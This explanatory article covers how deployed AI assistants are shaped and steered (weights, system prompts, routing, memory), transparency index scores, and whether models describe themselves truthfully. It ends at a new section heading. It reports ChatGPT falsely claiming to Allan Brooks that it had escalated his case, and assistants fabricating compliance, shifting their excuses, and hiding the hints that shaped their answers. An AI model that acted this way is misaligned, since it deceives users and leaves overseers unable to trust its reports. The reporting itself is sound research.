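# Transparency and User Steering of Deployed AI Systems

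## What determines how a deployed AI system answers?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, inside a product that a company (the provider) runs for the public. Users often try to change how an assistant behaves by rewording a request, changing a setting, rating an answer, or complaining to the provider. These efforts are called user steering, and a system's steerability is how reliably its output changes in the way the user asked and in no other way. Transparency here means how much of the system users can see while trying to steer it.

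How far any such effort gets depends on which part of the system it touches. A chat window presents a reply as one block of text, but seven parts shape it, and most of them are out of the user's sight. In roughly the order in which they act, they are:

| Part | What it is | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that fix the model's behaviour | The provider | Weeks or months for a new version, about a day to bring back an old one |
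| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of the user's first message | The provider, or an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model) | Hours |
| Routing | Automatic choice of which model, or how much computation, handles a message | The provider; the user in part, by picking a model | From one message to the next |
| Saved settings and memory | Standing requests and notes that the product puts back into later conversations | The user; the product also writes some notes itself | At once for settings, sometimes later for memory |
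| Tools | Web search, running code, reading files | The provider builds them; the user can switch some on or off | At once |
| Conversation | The messages, files and replies so far | The user | With each message |
| Sampling | The random draw that picks each word | The provider; the user can only ask again | With each new answer |

### What training fixes

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model, describes how a language model generates text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines. The last step gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks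 one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole model again to get the next.

Each run of the model computes P(next token | text so far, W), where W is the weights. Because these probabilities depend only on the text and the weights, every other part of the system must work by changing the text, choosing which weights to run, or affecting how the next token is drawn.

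Sampling is the step in which the program running a language model chooses the next token using the probabilities the model assigns. If the program chooses at random in proportion to those probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.6 comes up about six times in ten. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer, and the same question can get a noticeably different answer on a second try. If a user rewords a prompt once and gets a better answer, the improvement may be due to chance.

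The weights come from two stages of training. The model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does post-training. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many scores, called reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are included. This process can give a model a habit of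 using bullet points even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

Only the provider can redo this work, and it takes time. After GPT-4o came out in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. On 10 February 2026, it adjusted the tone of another ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2 Instant. Providers also withdraw models. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

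### What the provider and the product add

Editing a model's written instructions is much faster than retraining it. Each conversation in Claude's apps begins with a system prompt written by Anthropic. The company's *System prompts* explains that the prompt supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which other businesses use to build on the model. Their products can therefore run on the same weights with quite different instructions.

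One paragraph of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows how a model's answers depend on both its weights and its prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic added a short account of the episode to the prompt, which says that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". Without that paragraph or web search, the same model would have no information about the episode.

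In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of their interests. OpenAI had to change both the system prompt and the model's weights to fix this. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours.

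Developers also use quick text edits to fix minor flaws. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Drew Breunig compares two versions of Anthropic's instructions and notes a new line telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls this a "hot fix", a software term for a hasty repair, and guesses that either the habit was hard to train out or Anthropic noticed it too late. This guess is consistent with the fact that editing a prompt is faster than retraining a model.

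The provider can also add text after the system prompt. Anthropic may attach reminders to a conversation when an automatic check is triggered. It adds one of these, meant to help Claude keep following its instructions in long conversations, to the end of the user's own message.

Routing can send successive messages to different models, with different weights. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to another model temporarily, message by message, when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Anthropic similarly routes queries on some risky topics from Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line, to Opus 5, and said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Users can also pick a model themselves, though the available models and levels of "thinking" depend on their plan and workspace,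 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Users can also adjust how the system answers through custom instructions and memory. Custom instructions are requests that a user saves once and the product adds to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limits as 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others, and changes take effect immediately, even in existing chats. ChatGPT originally saved a memory when a user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Since April 2025, it has also compiled memories in the background from past chats, a method OpenAI calls "dreaming", so a user may be steering future conversations without intending to. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

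Tools add outside text, such as search results or a program's output, and come with their own instructions. When the blogger Simon Willison asked Claude about its prompt, it described extra blocks for memory, search and file creation that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is unreliable evidence, but Anthropic confirms that chats with web search turned on use versions of the prompt that it does not publish.

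### Why a correction in a chat disappears

The context is all of this text, including the hidden instructions, the saved notes and the conversation. A correction changes the context but not the weights.

When a user corrects a wrong date, the assistant may use the right one for the rest of the chat because the correction is now in the text that the model processes each time it generates a token. This makes the right date a more likely continuation. The model's weights, which all its users share, have not changed, so the error is likely to return in a new chat that doesn't include the correction.

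The separation between weights and context is easy to see in Anthropic's apps, where a user can switch models mid-conversation, changing the weights but keeping the context. The Opus 5 prompt includes a warning that earlier messages in a thread may name a different model as their author, and that this may be correct.

Context windows have become very long. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a limit of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. A longer window keeps a correction in context for more of a conversation, but doesn't carry it over to the next one.

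A user's correction can affect later chats in two ways. The user or the product can save it, so that it appears as text at the start of later chats. The provider can also train on the conversation, which may slightly change the weights of a later model. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. This training happens after the chat, not during it, and uses many people's conversations at once.

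### Four spans of influence

A user's influence can therefore last for one answer, one conversation, as long as an account keeps a setting or memory, or into future models. The first three work through the context, while the fourth needs the provider to act. The provider can also change the current system for everybody by rewriting the system prompt, but a lasting change in the model's behavior generally requires new weights.

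A user's request to "stop using bullet points" applies to the rest of the conversation because it stays in the context, unlike "rewrite that without bullet points", which applies to one answer. The request doesn't change the model's weights, which keep whatever tendency towards lists they had, or the provider's default, which is the behaviour that applies when nobody has asked for anything else. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows bullets by default when the material is complicated enough for them to help, but instructs Claude always to comply if a person explicitly asks for none. The published prompt for Opus 5 has the same default but lacks that instruction. If routing sends one of this user's messages to Opus 5, the request is still in the context, but the system prompt no longer includes an explicit instruction to follow it.

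Next, the user saves "stop using bullet points" as a custom instruction, which Claude calls a user preference. The same words now appear in every ordinary conversation on the account, though how consistently the model follows them is an open question. They have no effect on a colleague's account or on an operator's separate product that uses the same model. ChatGPT users can also start a temporary chat with personalisation off, which leaves out saved instructions.

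Finally, the user gives a bulleted answer a thumbs-down. The rating isn't added to the text the model uses to generate its next answer, so on its own it won't fix the formatting in this conversation or in the user's later ones. Instead, it sends a record to the provider. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles and preferences, and may train models on it. The company separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, so it seems the rating can't be used to change the answers for that user alone. If the rating has any effect, it will be on a later model, which will also be shaped by many other people's ratings and used by people who like bullet points.

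Both companies have changed formatting for everyone. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offered to a weekly audience of a billion, to avoid unnecessary formatting. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.0 instructed Claude to write reports and explanations without bullets unless someone asked for a list, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 relaxed this rule. Breunig complained that Fable 5.0 packed curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs, and blames the rule in part. That is one reader's diagnosis, and nobody tested it with an experiment. If it is right, the rule made the prose worse even for people who had never complained about lists.

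The controls for changing one's own experience are separate from those for changing the system for everyone. ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* confirms that turning it off keeps new conversations out of training. Custom instructions still work when the setting is off. The separation is not complete, however. Unless a user has opted out, OpenAI also uses information from their custom instructions to teach its models to follow such instructions "without overdoing it". If a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training even if they have opted out. OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts or the API unless the organisation chooses to share it. An employee using ChatGPT at work can therefore have considerable control over the next answer without,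 by default, contributing to the next model's training data.

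## What can users see of the system they are using?

A user of ChatGPT or Claude can read their own messages, the replies and, usually, the name of the model. The company decides how much of the rest of the system they can see, and companies differ a good deal in what they show.

The most systematic evidence on this comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. It is the latest edition listed on the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Its scores describe each company's leading model as of May 2025: o3 for OpenAI, Claude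 4 for Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Grok 3 for xAI. All four companies have released newer models since.

### System prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's apps. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which documents the evidence for Anthropic's transparency score, includes the full prompt for Claude Opus 4. The prompt explains several habits that a user might otherwise attribute to the model's character. In it, Anthropic told Claude never to open a reply by calling a question good or fascinating, and not to explain its refusals, "since this comes across as preachy and annoying". A user who got a curt refusal from Opus 4 could have read the prompt and learned that the curtness was deliberate.

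Outsiders can also check a company's announcement against a published prompt. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's prompt for political neutrality, with guidelines such as avoiding unsolicited political opinions. Anyone who doubted this could compare the old and new wording, as Breunig later did with the Fable prompts.

The published text leaves out the web-search versions and anything other businesses write for their own products. If a shop's customer-service bot runs on Claude, customers can read its instructions only if the shop publishes them.

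OpenAI got no point for its system prompt in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, where the entry reads "Not disclosed" with no reason given. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave, so ChatGPT users can read the general rules but not the instructions given at the start of a particular chat. xAI started posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects.

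### Which model answered

The model name on the screen may not tell users exactly which version they are using. OpenAI gives software developers two kinds of label. One, such as "gpt-4", automatically points to the newest release. The other carries a date, such as "gpt-4-0613", and refers to a fixed version until OpenAI retires it, with at least three months' notice. The menu in the ChatGPT app lists names without dates, and "GPT-4o" kept the same name there through every major update in its first year.

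Two people can also be using different systems on the same day. Google told the index team that it may release a new model to a small share of users first, and may phase releases by country and language. Providers can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision (with fewer digits) to make it cheaper to run, sometimes with a small loss of quality. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed the precision at which it served its model, and Anthropic called that information proprietary.

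Routing widens the gap between the name and the model, and it caused a public row in September 2025. ChatGPT users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that replies to emotional messages sounded different. OpenAI was sending those messages to another model. It had announced at the start of the month that it would reroute some sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had picked, but users complained that ChatGPT didn't tell them when it switched. In a statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley acknowledged the strong reactions, described the routing as a test of a new safety system, and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

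That offer is awkward to use because the system routes each message separately. The question "which model are you?" is a new, calm message, so it could go back to GPT-4o even if a different model wrote the reply the user was asking about. The user also has to trust the model's answer, and models are often wrong about themselves.

Anthropic published an average rate for its routing, which helps users judge how common the practice is, but they can't tell from it whether the system rerouted their own session.

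None of the index's 100 indicators covers routing. A company could score full marks without ever telling a user which model had answered them.

### Reasoning and memory

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI showed users summaries of o3's working and told the index team that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought" directly visible, meaning text that it had not trained to meet its rules for answers. For Claude 4, Anthropic used a smaller model to condense the longest chains. It said that only about 5% of chains needed condensing, and users could read the rest in full. Long chains probably come from hard problems, so users may get a paraphrase when they would most like the original. Even the full working may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

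Both companies got the point for reasoning, but a company could also earn it by giving a justification while hiding the working, so a user can't tell from the score whether the working is visible.

Wan and colleagues also did not score memory in the sense that matters to an individual user. Users can reread the custom instructions they wrote. A list of saved notes is less informative because it shows what the product has stored but not which notes it put into the context for a given answer. One rough test is to ask the same question several times in temporary chats with personalisation off. If an odd assumption in the original answer does not reappear, memory is a likely cause.

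### Release notes

All 13 companies publish a change log. The point is easy to earn because the log only has to record new features, fixes or performance improvements for each version. The entries CRFM quotes from Anthropic's log cover new models, image support for one of them, and a more efficient way to use tools. Developers need this information, but a person wondering why Claude had stopped using bullet points would have learned more from the system prompts.

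Six of the companies, including xAI and Meta, did not disclose how they label, update and retire versions. Amazon became less open about this. In 2024 it promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move, but in 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for their successors, the Nova models.

For readers who don't want a technical document, Anthropic (2026) runs a "Transparency Hub" with short summaries of each model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Its model report, dated 2 October 2026, covers models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

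### The scores

The index groups its indicators by subject. Four of the groups bear most directly on what a user can see or find out:

| Group of indicators | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour policy (rules, response style, system prompt, reasoning) | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Release (including change log and versioning) | 63% | 75% | 88% | 50% | 69% |
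| Monitoring after release (including user feedback) | 71% | 57% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| Usage data | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Total score out of 100 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 14 | 41 |

Companies were much more willing to publish what their models should do than what happened once people used them. For example, to earn the point for the feedback indicator, a company had to explain how users could send feedback and publish a summary of what they sent. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but both scored zero. OpenAI said it publishes no such summary, and Anthropic told the team that it was "unable to provide" one. A user who reports a fault to either company therefore has no official way to learn how many other people have reported it.

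Neither company said how many queries its model handled. Anthropic did better on the rest of the usage group because it publishes research that sorts conversations by topic and by country. Some high scores in this group mean less than they appear to, because the scoring rules generally count a company's statement that it lacks the information as a disclosure. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, scored 80% and 100% partly by making such statements.

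The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and the researchers titled their own summary for Stanford HAI *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The two averages are not really comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered another 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They deliberately made several indicators stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities in almost any terms, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, were new.

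The share of companies that agreed to write a report on themselves when the team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team used public sources to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own, partly because a company's own report can include previously unpublished information.

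Still, some of the decline was probably real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in the second, and a few of the losses did not come from new indicators. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025. Meta published the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but nothing similar for Llama 4. We can't tell from the totals how much of the 17-point fall comes from changes like these. They are also a poor guide for users, since 34 of the 100 points are for information about how a company built its model, such as its training data, energy use and costs.

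### What outside evaluators see

Some outsiders see far more than users do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The public mostly gets summaries of these, if anything.

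METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this private evidence had influenced its conclusions, which helps, but readers still can't check those conclusions themselves.

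Evaluators' access grew again in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

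Users benefit from this indirectly if evaluators find a serious problem and the company fixes it. It does very little to help a user work out why their own chat changed. METR's pilot was about AI agents inside the companies, so a user's routing history or saved memories would not have been relevant.

### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Companies mostly cite competition or security to justify withholding information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, arguing, for example, that knowing how much computing it used in training, combined with other details, could help rivals and "bad actors" work out its methods.

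The competition argument is plausible for training methods but weaker for system prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic sell rival assistants and got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, yet Anthropic publishes its system prompts and OpenAI did not. Anthropic was still publishing them in 2026, which suggests that it finds any competitive harm tolerable.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, but that is only limited evidence that other companies could be as open, because IBM has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI and more to gain. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and its business customers want assurances about where a model came from.

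A company might reasonably hesitate to publish a summary of user complaints because it would show competitors where its product is weak, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the index team that reason. Difficulty is a weak excuse, since Anthropic has already sorted a million consumer conversations into categories and published the results, and it could presumably do something similar with thumbs-down comments. IBM got full marks for monitoring after release, so it must have published some kind of feedback summary.

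The security case for secrecy depends heavily on how much detail a company would disclose. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Anthropic does not commit to publishing security incidents, and told the index team that doing so could show attackers its weak points. OpenAI says it publishes a full analysis of any material incident within five business days of recovery, but it withheld the prompts that Anthropic makes public. Given these differences, at least some of the secrecy seems to be company habit.

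OpenAI has a different reason for summarising chains of thought, which concerns what the text might contain. Open-weight models are a partial test of this concern. DeepSeek released R1 even though anyone who runs it on their own computer can read its full chain of thought. But DeepSeek gives its weights away, so it has less reason to worry about a competitor training on the output.

The remaining worry is that people who know the exact rules can word their requests to get around them. But publishing a rule doesn't always make it easier to evade. The Opus 4 prompt told Claude to refuse to write malicious code even if the user claimed an educational purpose, so anyone who read it would learn that this excuse was supposed to fail. Knowing exactly what triggers an automatic check would be more useful to someone trying to avoid it, so there is a good case for keeping those triggers secret. That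 case doesn't justify hiding a switch between models. OpenAI had already offered to name the active model to anyone who asked, so a label on each reply would give away little more.

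## Can users trust what the system says about itself?

When a user asks an assistant why it gave a strange answer, it will usually give an explanation that sounds reasonable. A language model writes about itself the same way it writes about anything else, by continuing the text in its context. If the context contains the relevant fact, the explanation may well be right. For example, a model can often list its tools because the provider described them in the system prompt. Otherwise, the model writes what its training makes likely, and that training included a lot of text about how people and companies explain themselves.

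Much of what users want to know isn't in the model's context. A model has no access to its own training records or to records of what the company did with a chat after it ended. The context also generally doesn't show that the system sent the previous message to a different model.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot, which was running Meta's Llama 3.1, for links to its sources. The chatbot refused. When the user asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sites. The user objected that this made no sense, and the chatbot dropped both reasons, writing instead that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. The claim about instructions may be true, but the one about training data is doubtful, since models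 like Llama learn from huge amounts of web text. The user couldn't check either claim, and received the new explanation only because they had rejected the old one.

### The Allan Brooks case

In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that neither was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then got the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis. The transcript is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

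Once Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chat so that OpenAI could fix the problem for other people. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked for proof. As Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into*, ChatGPT answered that the conversation had automatically set off a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it had also triggered one manually. It later added that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

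None of this had happened. ChatGPT could not start a human review, and it had no access to the system OpenAI uses to flag problem conversations. Adler knew this from his four years at OpenAI, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he began to wonder whether the company had added the ability since he left. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, he asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. Brooks could hardly have been expected to work this out himself. He sensibly asked for proof, but he had to ask the same system that had made the claim, which could only produce more text.

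The story was plausible partly because a similar system exists. Adler said OpenAI had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that the company had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety process. So a real warning system may have been available in Brooks's case, but ChatGPT had no access to it and could not trigger it.

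Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the chats. Adler found the replies largely generic or misdirected, including advice on personalisation settings. Support did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. This failure is separate from ChatGPT's, and in some ways worse, because these messages did reach the company.

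OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress, for example by encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement she quotes does not mention the false claims about escalation.

A false confirmation like this can do harm even when the user is well. Someone who thinks they have reported a fault has little reason to look for the real reporting channel, so the company may never hear about the fault.

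### How often do chatbots misdescribe their abilities?

The largest relevant count comes from people in situations similar to Brooks's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the logs recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The team defined 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message against the definitions from 0 to 10. For most behaviours, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

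One of the 28 was the chatbot misrepresenting its own capabilities. Gemini flagged this in 36.7% of chatbot messages, averaged across the 19 users, and every user received at least five such messages.

That figure is probably much too high. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with Gemini on only 5 of the 14 messages it had marked. If that proportion held for all the marked messages, the rate would be about 13%, though with so few checks it could easily be half that or nearly double. The human judgments were also unreliable. Two of three raters rejected a message in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground, and the researchers later decided it probably should have counted.

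The definition is also very broad, covering claims of access to private data, promises the chatbot can't keep, and even physical acts in sexual role-play, so we can't tell from this number how often chatbots falsely claim to have filed a report. And because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, we can't infer much from it about ordinary users. Inconsistent claims can also confuse users. In the logs, one user complained to a chatbot about its access to some material: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't".

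O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. All were with versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that could not access the web, run code or remember earlier chats. In 450 of them, a user asked for something that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that it could open a web page.

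The researchers sorted the assistant's replies into five types, and a single conversation could contain several:

| Type of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusing | A user asked whether the assistant had run a function, and it answered that it could only write code, not run it |
| Answering with qualifications | It updated code for the "latest" version of a library, but warned that its knowledge stopped at a certain date |
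| Funnelling to a different task | A user asked for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206, and got a Python script instead of a number |
| Fabricating compliance | A user asked for a reminder to make a phone call in two days, and the assistant confirmed that it had set one for 2pm |
| Attempting the task without raising limitations | It calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about 255 |

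The reminder resembles what happened to Brooks, on a smaller scale. The assistant had no calendar, and it even made up the time. In another conversation, it claimed to have tested its code on a website. In a third, a user said their laptop had died during an earlier chat about physics, and the assistant offered to continue that chat, though it had no record of it.

O'Brien and colleagues searched 450 conversations only for explicit refusals, using phrases such as "I cannot", and found at least one in 138 of them (31%). This is a minimum, because the search missed less direct admissions. Many of the replies in the other 69% were qualified answers or honest attempts, so 69% is not the fabrication rate.

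The assistant refused 63% of requests for an image or another non-text result, but only 25% of requests to use the web. This makes sense, because a convincing summary of an unread page is much easier to write than a picture is to fake in plain text. Users also seemed to learn more from visible failures. Of the internet addresses from which someone had assumed web access, 18% were the source of the same assumption in another conversation, while nobody repeated a request for an image. But people who failed to get an image may have stopped using the service, which would produce the same pattern.

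Many assistants can now search the web, run code and save notes, so some of these requests would no longer be mistakes, but the assistant's claims are no easier to judge. "I've checked the page" could be true in one product and false in another built on the same model, or true only when a particular setting is on. Users can also still make the opposite mistake and give up on something the product can do because the model incorrectly responded that it couldn't.

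### Apologies and promises to improve

Chatbots often respond to a complaint by apologising and promising to do better. Magnus and colleagues argue that these are not real apologies. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. One is a commitment not to repeat the wrong, which the person apologising shows over time by resisting chances to do so. A recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold has almost none of the twelve features. Magnus and colleagues put chatbot apologies in the same class, even though they are wordier and seem to fit the occasion.

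Smith's list describes an ideal apology, so falling short of it doesn't prove that something isn't an apology. The paper therefore also argues that apologising is the act of taking responsibility and beginning to repair a relationship. This requires someone who can intend to change and be held to it, and the paper argues that a chatbot has no such intentions.

People often learn something true from a chatbot's factual claims by reading them as though somebody were asserting them. The paper argues that treating an apology as a useful fiction in the same way doesn't work, because factual claims direct our attention to the world, whereas pretending that a chatbot is sorry just adds to the fiction about the chatbot. The paper accepts that an apology could be informative if the chatbot apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. The chatbots described in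 the paper don't work this way. When one author told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer from "the other day" had cost $130, it apologised at length without knowing what the question had been.

Memory features seem like a problem for this argument, which relies partly on chatbots forgetting everything when a chat ends. Suppose a user complains that ChatGPT keeps misspelling her company's name, and it promises to get it right in future. A saved note of the correct spelling can help it do so in later chats, but the user may read the same promise even if the product saves nothing. The list of saved memories is better evidence than the promise, although a saved note doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

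Magnus and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that better performance after an apology wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a decision to change. That seems right if the question is whether the chatbot has taken responsibility. But a user with a misspelt company name mostly wants the spelling fixed, and for that it would be enough if the chatbot dependably did what it promised. They also accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, which would give it "something like" the commitment in Smith's list.

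Memory could not have fulfilled Brooks's request, however. He wanted OpenAI to change ChatGPT for other people, and a note on his own account can't do that. Only OpenAI could have promised that change and made it.

### Does the stated reasoning match the real cause?

Explanations of a single answer are harder to check than claims about reports or reminders, because the cause of the answer lies inside the model. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

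*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not a sign of an honest account.

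The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. METR later tried more complicated hints that the models could use only by working through them in writing, and the chains of thought nearly always revealed those hints. So written reasoning is probably a better guide to how a model did a long calculation than to why it preferred one restaurant over another.

An explanation that a user asks for afterwards has a further weakness, because the model has already produced its answer when it writes the explanation. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which wasn't the method it had used.

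Models seem to have some access to their internal states. In experiments published in October 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey artificially activated a concept inside a model and then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual "thought". At the most effective setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when none had been added. This is evidence of introspection, but a 20% success rate is far too low for users to rely on a model's explanation of why an answer went wrong. The models tested are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

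### Better evidence than the model's word

For some questions, users can check records that the model doesn't write. Moore and colleagues found that ChatGPT's official export files recorded which model produced a message and when. Checking these files is a better first step than asking the model which one it is, though they didn't test whether the label catches every temporary switch. The files also contain some messages that the chat window hides but that can influence the visible reply.

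Users can also check an assistant's stated reason by turning personalisation off and asking again, the same rough test that works for memory. If the assistant says its answers are short because of a saved preference, but they stay just as short with personalisation off, the explanation was probably wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies show an assistant's abilities outside the conversation, with icons or a standard "specs sheet". They think it may matter more to list common features that are missing, because people tend to overestimate what an assistant can do. If Brooks had seen the line "This assistant cannot send reports to the company", he would have had the answer to his question without asking the assistant.

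Teaching people how models work might help too, but there is little evidence so far. Lincroft and colleagues compared their tool for looking inside a model with an established teaching tool in a test with 61 non-experts, and found no detectable difference in what the two groups knew afterwards. They also describe an earlier study of interactive lessons in which people's scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

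## How precisely can a prompt steer an answer?

When a user asks an assistant to make a text easier to read, it usually does, but it may also simplify the text far more than the user wanted, halve its length, or make it oddly formal. A precise answer would change only what the user asked to change, and by the right amount. Researchers measure this precision in several ways, and their results give rather different impressions of how well models do.

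### Steering error

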